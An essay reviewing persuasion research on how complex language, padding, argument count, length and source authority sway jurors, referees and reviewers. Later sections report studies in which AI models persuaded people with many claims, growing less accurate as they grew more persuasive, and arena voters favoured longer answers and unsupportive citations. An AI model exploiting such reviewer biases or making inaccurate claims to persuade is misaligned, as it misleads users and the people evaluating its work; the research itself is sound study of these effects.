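Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, had already found a similar pattern outside the courtroom. They described a novel product and attributed it to either an expert inventor or a novice. In one study they varied how long people saw the description, and in another how much background knowledge people had. People relied on the inventor's expertise to form their attitudes only when comprehension was low. Because the difficulty did not come from impressive language, this result is cleaner evidence that poor comprehension itself makes people rely on the source.

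*Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000), the closest follow-up to the PCB trial, came from the same laboratory and reports three experiments on how mock jurors respond to an expert's pay, credentials and record of testifying. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified often, and this was most likely when the testimony was complex. Complexity thus gave more influence to a cue that counted against the expert, whereas in the PCB trial the cue had favoured him, a pattern that fits the two-route account.

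An experiment on the expert's gender fits the two-route account less well. According to The Jury Expert, a periodical about trials, a female expert had an advantage when the testimony was simple, and technical language may have counted against her because it clashed with what people expected of a woman. Under the two-route account, a cue such as gender should matter least when jurors can follow the testimony.

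None of these experiments crossed complexity with argument quality, but Obertynski's master's thesis, *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople* (1996), tried to. In it, 167 students listened to a speech about plea bargaining that opposed their views. The speaker had high or low status, the wording was simple or complex, and the arguments were meant to be strong or weak. The students did not perceive the intended difference in argument strength, so the main test was not possible. When the wording was simple, students' attitudes were related to both their favourable and unfavourable thoughts, but when it was complex, only to their favourable ones. Objections seem to have mattered less when the speech was hard to follow, much as Festinger and Maccoby supposed for distraction. Obertynski also found several differences between men and women, possibly because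 of a controversial local plea bargain, and doubted that the two-route models apply well to such emotional issues. In the same year, Hafer, Reynolds and Obertynski published an article on complex language in appeals to laypeople.

A later experiment with 120 participants managed to vary the strength of the arguments and the difficulty of their wording independently. Argument strength made less difference when the arguments were hard to understand, as the two-route account predicts. However, the researchers had to revise their model of the thoughts linking difficulty to attitudes before it fitted the data.

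### When difficulty counts against the author

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked 110 Stanford students about their essays, and 86 per cent admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether complicated language has that effect on readers.

In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. He left some excerpts unchanged, and in others he replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the moderately altered versions −0.17 and the heavily altered ones −2.1. Mechanical substitution can produce clumsy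 sentences, so in another experiment he replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. Readers rated the author of the simplified abstract as more intelligent, at 4.80 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.26 for the original.

His explanation is processing fluency, which Bullock et al. (2019) define as the ease or difficulty with which people process new information. Easy processing feels pleasant, and people may mistake that feeling for a quality of the text or its author. In support, Oppenheimer printed the same application excerpt in either a normal or a hard-to-read font, and students who read the hard-to-read version rated the author less intelligent (4.04 against 4.50). Clumsy writing cannot explain the difference, because the words were identical.

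The samples were small and some of the statistics are weaker than reported. Oppenheimer gives p < 0.05 for the overall effect in the first experiment, but his test value corresponds to about 0.09. A separate correlation between complexity and lower ratings is significant at the 0.05 level. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test. All the participants were Stanford students, who could probably work out what the long words meant, and Oppenheimer warns that people who cannot might respond differently.

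In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken's participants credited the source for a message they could understand and thought less of messages they could not. In an experiment from the 1980s, judges and research attorneys at a California appellate court compared a legal argument in plain language with the same argument in legalese, and found the legalese unpersuasive. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, tested whether judges can win support by using complex language. They found that complex wording could make people less willing to accept the less divisive of two US Supreme Court decisions.

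### Where readers put the blame

Oppenheimer's last experiment suggests why the effect does not always go the same way. He gave 27 students an excerpt from an application, some in a normal copy and some in a faint, streaky copy from a printer low on toner. Those who got the faint copy were *more* inclined to admit the applicant (2.0 against −1.8) and thought the author more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0). The low toner was obviously not the author's fault, and Oppenheimer thinks the students tried to allow for the difficulty and overcorrected. The experiment was small and needs replication, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty simply puts readers in a bad mood and lowers all their ratings.

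If readers blame the author for a text's difficulty, it should count against him. If they blame the subject, they can excuse him and may think he has mastered something hard. The setting affects which explanation comes to mind. Few people expect an application essay to need long words, but most jurors expect toxicology to be difficult. Oppenheimer makes a similar point about dissertations, and adds that specialists may find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. A reader who blames her own lack of training may trust the author because she doesn't think she can judge the claim herself. No study described here asked readers what they blamed for the difficulty and then measured whether this affected their acceptance of the claim, so this account is still partly conjecture.

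An author's fame alone does not seem to stop readers from rating the author lower when a text is hard to follow. Oppenheimer gave 39 students one of two translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and told only half of them who wrote it. Those who knew rated the author's intelligence at 6.5 after the simpler translation and 5.6 after the harder one, while the others gave 4.7 and 4.0. The harder translation lowered ratings by a similar amount in both groups, and knowing the name raised them by 1.8 points with the easy text and 1.6 with the hard one. If load had made students rely on the author's reputation, the name should have raised ratings more with the hard text. *Persuasion and Pragmatics* describes a more direct test of the "guru effect", the idea that readers interpret obscure passages generously when they respect the source. A credible source improved attitudes towards messages on which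 people had no strong view, but the difficulty of the text had no significant effect.

These results may conflict less with the PCB trial than they appear to. Jurors had to reach a verdict on a technical question, and many probably had nothing better than credentials to go on, whereas students judging Descartes's intelligence did not have to decide whether he was right. The kind of difficulty may matter too. In an experiment on legal provisions, dense jargon was associated with greater perceived authority when the sentence structure was simple. An author who uses technical terms in short, clear sentences might therefore seem expert without annoying readers much.

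Oppenheimer mentions work with Monin suggesting that people in a hurry need a much more obvious outside cause for a text's difficulty before they stop holding it against the text. A hurried referee might then mark down a sound paper because its subject is difficult, where a less hurried one would allow for that. The hurried referee would be more likely to reject papers but no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones.

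### Technical decoration

An author can also add a little technical material that is irrelevant to the argument. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half the explanations also included logically irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans showed activity in a region already known to be involved. People without training, students taking a neuroscience course and neuroscience experts all preferred the good explanations. But the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, especially when the explanations were circular. It did not make them more satisfying to the experts.

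Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated the basic finding in 2015 with 385 students in four experiments. Superfluous neuroscience made both good and circular explanations more appealing, and it had a larger effect than superfluous material from other sciences. Adding pictures of brain scans to the text had no further effect. Similarly, in ten experiments by Robert Michael and colleagues in 2013, with almost 2,000 participants, a brain image did little or nothing to make a claim more convincing. The superfluous neuroscience seems to work by looking like part of the explanation, since people tend to think that brain facts explain mental ones.

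Kimmo Eriksson tried something similar with mathematics in 2012. He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and added to one of them a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but participants tended to rate the research more highly when it was included. Those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine showed no such effect. Eriksson ran only one experiment, but like Weisberg, he found that irrelevant material impressed only the people less able to check it. A research degree did not protect people outside their own field, which matters for referees who review work that borrows methods from another discipline.

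The added sentence is too short to overload anyone, so decoration acts mainly as a cue. It is a poor cue because any author can add decoration without improving the work.

### Jurors and flawed studies

Jurors may not notice bad science in technical testimony even when they follow every word. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested this in 2009 with 248 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a child abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws. It lacked a control group, its groups differed in something besides what was being tested, or the experimenter could have influenced the results. Participants rated the evidence lower than the sound version only when the control group was missing. This flaw may be easier to notice than a hidden difference between groups, because it leaves nothing to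 compare the results with.

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) cites work in which mock jurors were less likely to recognise flaws in scientific evidence when the expert used complex language, and more likely to rely on what he was paid and how often he testified. It also cites a study in which the validity of an expert's research influenced only jurors who enjoyed thinking hard. In the paper's own mock trial, two opposing experts presented research of different quality. Individual jurors sided more often with the stronger research if they enjoyed thinking, or if a cross-examination had pointed out the flaws in the weaker study, which suggests that many jurors could take a flaw into account once someone else had found it.

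In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, jury-eligible participants rated research-based testimony as stronger than testimony about a supposed syndrome in abused children, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect this. They also rated the syndrome testimony as stronger than a control version, although both rested on clinical intuition. Naming a syndrome may have had the same effect as the irrelevant neuroscience.

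### Complex prose after language models

A referee who cannot check every step of a paper may take polished technical prose as a sign that its authors are careful. That makes some sense if such prose takes time and command of the subject to write, but authors can now produce it with very little effort by using language models. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how this has affected the reliability of that sign. They used more than 260,000 papers written since 2023 from three large repositories covering the natural sciences, biology and the social sciences. Most were preprints, which authors post publicly before peer review. To find papers written with a model's help, they compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, then looked for later abstracts that resembled the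 rewritten ones.

They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula that uses only the average length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51. A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign so that higher scores meant more complex text. The formula does not account for meaning, so a precise technical sentence and a padded one can receive the same score.

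Among papers without signs of a model's help, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers with such signs, which were more complex on average, it was associated with a lower chance. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. It also appeared when the researchers counted syllables per word, certain participial clauses or promotional language.

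The positive relationship among unassisted papers does not contradict Oppenheimer. He added unnecessary long words, whereas a research paper may need its technical vocabulary, and referees in the field will usually know it.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often disguises weak work, but their measure of quality depends on referees' judgment, which is itself in question. Among papers written without a language model, complex prose may go with good research, or it may simply impress referees. Among papers written with one, referees may have recognised the model's style and marked it down regardless of the research. The detector also covers only abstracts and misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. A very complex flagged abstract may be one that its authors hardly touched, in which case complexity would partly measure how little care they took. The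 data end in mid-2024, before models that write and reason much better.

If the reversal is real, complex prose counts in favour of papers written without a model's help and against those written with it. Referees could use this if they knew which papers had help, but authors don't always say. A referee who cannot tell has to treat all papers alike, so the two relationships partly cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that editors and referees who can no longer use prose as a shortcut may turn to the authors' reputations and institutions. That would hurt some of the researchers who have gained most from the models. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, those who adopted a model posted an estimated 89 per cent more papers in the biology and social science repositories.

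## Length and number of arguments as signs of strength

An author can lengthen an explanation as easily as he can make it sound technical, and readers notice length sooner. Even a code reviewer too distracted to consider the reasons for a change can see at a glance whether the explanation runs to two lines or two pages, and whether it gives one reason or nine. Unlike a stray equation, though, the extra length may contain real reasons to approve the change. If people agree more with longer messages, we cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they are responding to the size of the message or to its content.

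### Three arguments or nine

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave 168 students a message in favour of a new graduation exam. Some read that the university would introduce it the following year. Others read that it would do so in ten years, after they had left. The message contained three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The researchers had pretested the arguments so that the strong and weak ones were about equally easy to understand. Afterwards the students rated the exam on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

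Students who would never sit the exam liked it more after nine arguments than after three, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. Among students who might have to sit it, adding arguments increased support for the exam when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak.

A rough formula, which is not Petty and Cacioppo's own, shows why the weak arguments are so informative. Let v be what one argument is worth to a reader who thinks about it, positive if it convinces her and negative if it provokes objections. Let w be the share of that worth she takes in, which rises with elaboration, and let k be what each argument adds merely by being there. After n arguments her attitude has moved by

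change = kn + w(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Suppose a strong argument is worth +0.5 points and a weak one −0.3. A reader who thinks everything through (w = 1, k = 0) moves 3 points toward the message's position after six more strong arguments and 1.8 points away from it after six more weak ones. A reader who only counts arguments (w = 0, k = 0.2) moves 1.2 points toward it either way. A half-attentive reader (w = 0.3, k = 0.2) moves 2.1 points toward it after the strong arguments and 0.7 after the weak ones. All three readers agree more after more strong arguments, so an experiment that uses only strong arguments can't distinguish them.

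The uninvolved students in Chaiken's 1980 experiment did not judge the message by its number of arguments, perhaps because they noticed the administrator's praise or insults more than the difference between two arguments and six. People who want to save effort evidently do not always rely on the number of arguments when they have another cue.

Real explanations usually mix good reasons with poor ones. Both two-route models imply that adding weak arguments to strong ones can make a message less persuasive to an involved reader, but the few early tests disagreed. Friedrich et al. (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, varied the number of strong arguments, the number of weak arguments and the readers' involvement, and found clear support for the prediction. The thoughts their participants listed suggest that involved readers combined favourable and unfavourable reactions into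 one judgment. An author who adds six poor reasons to three good ones would therefore be less persuasive to a careful reviewer and, if the 1984 result holds, more persuasive to a hurried one. Padding would then be the better choice if he expects most of his reviewers to be hurried.

### The same arguments at greater length

In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) kept the number of arguments at three and changed only their length. They also compared people who knew more about the topic with people who knew less, which is relevant to reviewers who care but lack the training to judge a claim.

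In a first session, students had two minutes to list what they believed about preserving the environment and two more to list things they had done about it. Wood and colleagues grouped the 120 students by whether they listed fewer than four items, four to six, or more than six. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favour of preservation. His strong arguments used evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while his weak ones relied on such things as the opinion of a friend's father, who sat on the board of a car company in Detroit. The long arguments averaged about 160 words, and the short ones 83 words in the strong version and 71 in the weak. The long versions were more detailed but gave essentially the same information, and pretest readers rated the two lengths as similar in strength and ease.

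The table gives the students' opinions afterwards, adjusted for their earlier ones, on a scale from 1 to 15. Higher numbers mean the student moved further towards the speaker's position.

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

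The least knowledgeable students moved about 1.5 points further after long arguments than after short ones. The most knowledgeable students moved only 0.1 points further after long arguments, but 1.1 points further after strong arguments than after weak ones. None of these groups came close to abandoning support for environmental preservation. The average rose from 2.18 before the interview to 4.21 after it, still well on the side of preservation.

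The evidence that knowledge changes the effect of length is weaker than the table suggests. Length had a significant effect in only one of the three groups, the students who knew least, but that does not establish that the groups differ from one another. Wood and colleagues had predicted a difference, but the direct test for it was not significant (p < 0.17). Their statistics imply that length moved the least knowledgeable group about 1.4 points more than it moved the most knowledgeable one, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. Each cell of the table represents only 8 to 14 students. The corresponding test for argument quality came closer to significance (p < 0.07), and its trend from low to high knowledge was significant.

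The students who knew least did notice quality, rating the strong messages at about 10.5 for validity and the weak ones at about 6.4. Yet their opinions, if anything, shifted more after the weak messages, though that difference could easily be chance. Wood and colleagues suggest that these students recognised strong messages by surface features, such as statistics and a respectable newspaper, but had too little confidence in that judgment to act on it. A reviewer in this position might tell a colleague that an explanation seemed weak and still approve the change.

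Students at all levels of knowledge also rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long (p = 0.05), so a long explanation may persuade partly by making its author seem to know more. But this impression did not change the knowledgeable students' opinions.

Wood and colleagues measured readers' knowledge but could not assign it at random. In a pretest, people who listed more about the environment also cared more about it (a correlation of 0.51), so the readers who knew little may also have had little interest. The amount a student could list about another topic, psychological research, did not predict how much her opinion changed. This makes a general difference in diligence unlikely, but it does not rule out a difference in concern for the environment.

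### Size, content or overload

One explanation of these results is that readers use length as a cue, following a rule that longer arguments are stronger. The other is that a longer message gives them more to be convinced by. The padded arguments in the 1985 study favour the first explanation, because they added words without adding reasons. But the long versions did contain more detail, and detail that seemed redundant to pretest readers might have been new to a student who had never thought about the subject.

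Several kinds of experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Adding weak arguments should raise agreement if people treat size as a sign of strength and lower it if they weigh the content. Adding cognitive load should strengthen the effect of size and weaken the effect of content. People convinced by the content should also be able to recall some of it, though remembering a claim does not prove that it convinced them.

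A longer list of claims might also persuade by making it more likely that a reader meets one she finds decisive. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being decisive for her, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46 per cent with 12 claims and 85 per cent with 37. This is a version of the content explanation, because she must still take in the decisive claim, but she has to think carefully about only that one.

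A large number of claims can also overload people. A listener who hears ten claims in a minute has no time to object to most of them, much as Festinger and Maccoby's distracted students had too little attention to argue back. Overload would make weak arguments more persuasive in large numbers, just as a size cue would, so the test with weak arguments cannot separate the two effects. Letting people read the same long message at their own pace could separate them, because the size cue would remain but most of the overload would disappear.

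However, fast speech can persuade without overloading listeners. Chaiken describes a 1976 study by Miller and colleagues in which people found faster speakers more credible and more persuasive. The researchers found no evidence that speed impaired comprehension or disrupted counterarguing, and concluded that listeners may simply have relied on how credible the speaker seemed.

### Counting claims in AI conversations

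Studies of conversations with language models can have far larger samples, and computers can count the claims in the conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 19 models to try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o, one of the 19 models, to extract the fact-checkable claims. The number of these claims in a message or conversation is its information density. For a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

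In each conversation the model followed one of eight randomly chosen prompts. One told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the plainest told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it, for example, to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or draw out the participant's views before arguing. The facts and evidence prompt was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plainest, and it also produced the most claims. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more agreement.

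Because the prompts were randomly assigned, the difference between 10.6 and 8.3 points is a causal effect of the information prompt. The 0.30 points per claim are not a causal effect, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims. A model that concentrates on evidence may also sound more expert, cite more official figures or stay closer to the subject, and any of these might persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but it comes from comparing eight prompts within each of four rounds of conversations, and the data are compatible with any value from 0.05 to 0.99. Elsewhere in the study, selecting replies that a second model predicted would persuade also raised both agreement and the number of claims in models that the researchers had trained themselves, and it raised both by less in models that companies had already trained extensively. This makes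 the number of claims a plausible cause. To establish it, researchers would have to vary the number while holding the kind of evidence constant, as Petty and Cacioppo did with three and nine arguments.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers'. But what made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78 per cent under the others. In the conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or between six and seven per conversation. Across all conditions, they made 5.6 claims on average, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

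The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims look like a by-product of producing so many claims, but they still make the number of facts a less valid cue for a reviewer. If she trusts a case more because it cites more facts, and the systems that cite the most facts are less accurate, she will tend to trust the less reliable systems more.

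### At human length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to manipulating the volume of argument directly. The study compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for persuading people. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a model. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters. It was still more persuasive after 43 of them had spent two four-hour sessions practising against it, reading their earlier conversations and seeing what the AI would have written in their place.

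The researchers then held the AI to the debaters' pace by setting a target of 51 words per message, close to the debaters' average of 54, and making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. The table compares the four kinds of persuader. The persuasion column gives the difference from the unconstrained AI in percentage points. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent.

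| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before a reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasion relative to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | −4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | 0 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the constrained or unconstrained AI, the loss of persuasiveness can be attributed to the constraint. But the constraint changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, and any of the three could be responsible. A delay of a minute and a half may irritate people, and participants said they enjoyed the constrained conversations less.

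Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims matters most to persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, it accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness. It was also more strongly related to persuasion than word count, which counts against the idea that participants responded to length alone. Slowing and shortening the AI's messages reduced participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

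The table shows a difficulty for this argument, because the constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded people no better. Within the AI conversations, roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with 4.2 more points. If every tripling added that much, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about three and a half points, well outside the margin of error. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained AI, the human persuaders were about 1.4 points ahead, although that could be chance. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones, or part of the AI's advantage came from something other than the number of claims, such as its speed.

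The two studies also imply different effects per claim. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the constrained AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, nearly twice the actual reduction. The models, issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but diminishing returns from additional claims would explain the gap. All the explanations are consistent with this. A reader who counts arguments may not be much more impressed by 37 than by 30, and the chance of meeting a decisive argument rises more slowly once it is high.

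The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. If volume worked only as a cue, one would expect knowledgeable listeners to ignore it almost entirely, as those in the 1985 study seemed to, but the lead shrank by less than a quarter. However, the more knowledgeable listeners were members of the public, not specialists, and may have been just as unable to check a figure about hospital waiting times. The content explanation also predicts a smaller lead among them, since people who know more about an issue will find fewer of the facts new. The result is therefore consistent with both explanations. It also concerns the whole difference between AI and human persuaders, and claims are only part of that difference.

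The participants' response to false claims does not settle the matter either. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who only counted claims might respond this way, but plausible falsehoods would also persuade people who weighed every claim carefully but could not check the facts.

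Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between the effects of more content, a better chance of hitting on the right argument, and the number of arguments acting as a cue. They add that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to argue back. The two-route account suggests a further test, because attitudes that rest on cues should fade sooner. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept 14 per cent of its effect and the humans 5 per cent, so the AI's effect had faded no faster. But so little of either effect remained that these percentages are too uncertain to count for much, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

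So neither study separates the effect of a cue from the effect of content. An experiment could do so by having the AI make either 12 or 37 claims in messages of equal length, using claims that a pretest had found either convincing or weak, and letting participants read at their own pace. It would be expensive, but would have needed only a small part of the 2025 study's 76,977 participants.

### Longer answers from AI systems

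Researchers can check people's judgments on questions with known answers, unlike judgments about policy, where there is no agreed answer. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from language models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

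In signal detection terms, a reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones has a d', or ability to tell them apart, of about 1.1. If longer explanations raise her impression of every answer, right or wrong, by half a standard deviation, she will accept 91 per cent of the correct answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, with no change in d'. Steyvers and colleagues also found that when they reworded explanations to reflect the model's confidence, based on its internal probabilities, people overestimated the model's accuracy less and became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

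People who compare AI answers for a living, or for fun, seem to favour longer ones too. On Chatbot Arena, a website that publishes rankings of language models, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In August 2024 its operators published an analysis of how far style affected the votes. Their method, in simplified form, assumes that

log odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + g(l_A − l_B)

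where s is a model's underlying strength, l is the length of its answer and g is the weight that voters give to length. If g is zero, two equally strong models each win half the time. If the longer answer gains 0.4 on the log-odds scale, it wins about 60 per cent of the votes. The operators also included headings, lists and bold type, and found that voters favoured longer answers and that length mattered more than the other features. When they removed the estimated influence of style, some models fell in the ranking, including GPT-4o-mini, and others rose, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

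As in the experiments, a longer answer may win these votes because it covers a point that the shorter one left out. In that case, a correction that removes the whole effect of length takes away credit the model deserved. Steyvers and colleagues could check how often the longer answer was more accurate, but the operators could not, because voters' questions are often open-ended. The preference for longer answers matters beyond the rankings because developers train their models partly on human ratings of this kind.

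Citations allow a stricter test, because someone can check whether a source supports the sentence it is attached to. In 2025 Mihran Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes they had collected in Search Arena, a similar arena for AI systems that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Such citations gave voters no more reason to believe the answer, so the content explanation does not fit well here unless voters misread the sources. It is more likely that most voters never opened them, since reading ten web pages can take an hour and counting ten citations takes a second or two.

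## The authority of the source

When Search Arena voters count ten citations without opening one, they rely on the standing of pages they have not read. Reviewers rely on people's standing in the same way, as when a code reviewer approves a change because a senior engineer wrote it, or a juror believes the professor with the longer list of publications. An author can add padding and jargon with little effort, but a professorship or a good record takes years to earn. A source's standing therefore often does predict whether the claim is true, which makes it harder to say when a reviewer is wrong to rely on it.

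### A commission and a high-school class

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 University of Missouri students that the new chancellor was collecting proposals for changing the university. They asked the students to rate the broadcast quality of one proposal, supposedly for the campus radio. The proposal argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Half the students believed the change might come the following year, and half that it would come in ten years. Some heard that the proposal was based on a report by a local high-school class, others that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

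The same man read every version, and all versions were the same length and had eight arguments. Students therefore could not prefer one just because it made more points, as they could in Chaiken's experiment a year earlier. The strong arguments cited data, for instance that the exam had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

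The table gives average attitudes towards the exam in standard deviations from the overall mean. Another 18 students who heard no proposal averaged −0.18.

| Arguments and supposed source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

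Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments produced about 1.1 standard deviations more agreement than weak ones, and the commission's name added about 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments added 0.3 and the name added 0.7. These uninvolved students recalled as many of the arguments as the involved students did, so they had taken in the arguments but made little use of them.

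The experiment's result about the source is fragile. The difference in the source's influence between involved and uninvolved students only just reached significance (F = 3.92, against a threshold of 3.91), with about 18 students per condition. Uninvolved students who were told the proposal came from the commission did not support it significantly more than students who had heard no message. Part of the gap between the sources may have come from students rating the proposal lower when it was attributed to schoolchildren. The experiment also varied how much students cared, but not how well they could follow the message. The PCB trial is better evidence about people who care but cannot follow, since credentials there had more influence when the testimony was technical.

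Petty and colleagues also asked how qualified the author was to speak on the topic. The commission's name raised that rating by 1.1 points on an 11-point scale, while strong arguments raised it by 2.7. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* uses these ratings to reinterpret the 1981 results, suggesting that people may first judge the source's expertise from the arguments and then base their attitude on that impression. In a later study by Reimer, perceived expertise accounted for part of the effect of argument quality. Similarly, a code reviewer who finds the first half of an explanation convincing might decide that its author knows his subject, and therefore accept the second half, which she cannot follow.

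### What careful readers do with a name

In the 1981 experiment, authority lost most of its influence once the students had a reason to think about the arguments, but those arguments were clearly good or clearly bad. Chaiken and Maheswaran also used ambiguous arguments in their answering-machine experiment, reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). When the arguments were ambiguous, the source swayed even people who thought their opinion mattered, partly by biasing their thoughts about the evidence.

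Suppose a referee thinks the odds that a paper is right are 3 to 1 if it comes from a famous laboratory and 1 to 3 if it comes from an unknown one. Three of its results could be read either way, so they should leave her estimates at 75 and 25 per cent. But she lets the laboratory's name decide how she reads each one. If 15 per cent of the patients dropped out of a trial, for example, she assumes that the famous laboratory looked into the reasons and that the unknown one was careless. If each such reading doubles the odds for the famous laboratory and halves them for the unknown one, she ends at 24 to 1 and 1 to 24, or 96 and 4 per cent. She has counted the name four times, once in her initial odds and once for each result, and a fourth ambiguous result would move her estimates even further apart.

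It is reasonable to give the laboratory's name some weight, since a careful laboratory is more likely to have ruled out an ordinary explanation for an odd result. But she already did that by starting at 3 to 1. If she counts the name again with every result, she will also believe that the evidence persuaded her.

In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), students in a happy or sad mood read a message from a highly credible source. When the message was ambiguous, the source had more influence on the sad students' attitudes and biased their thoughts about the message. Sad people generally examine messages more closely than happy people do, so the source's authority seems to have worked through careful thought. The experimenters called the test preliminary, and it could not show the effect of a less credible source because every student read a message from the credible one.

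Effort therefore helps a reviewer most with claims she can settle, for instance by running the code or reworking the calculation, because the answer then does not depend on who wrote the paper. When she cannot settle a claim, more effort mostly gives her more material to interpret, and the author's name can influence each interpretation. Raising the stakes would not fix this. An editor could not easily spot the problem either, because the reviewer's report would look as if she had weighed the evidence.

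### When to defer

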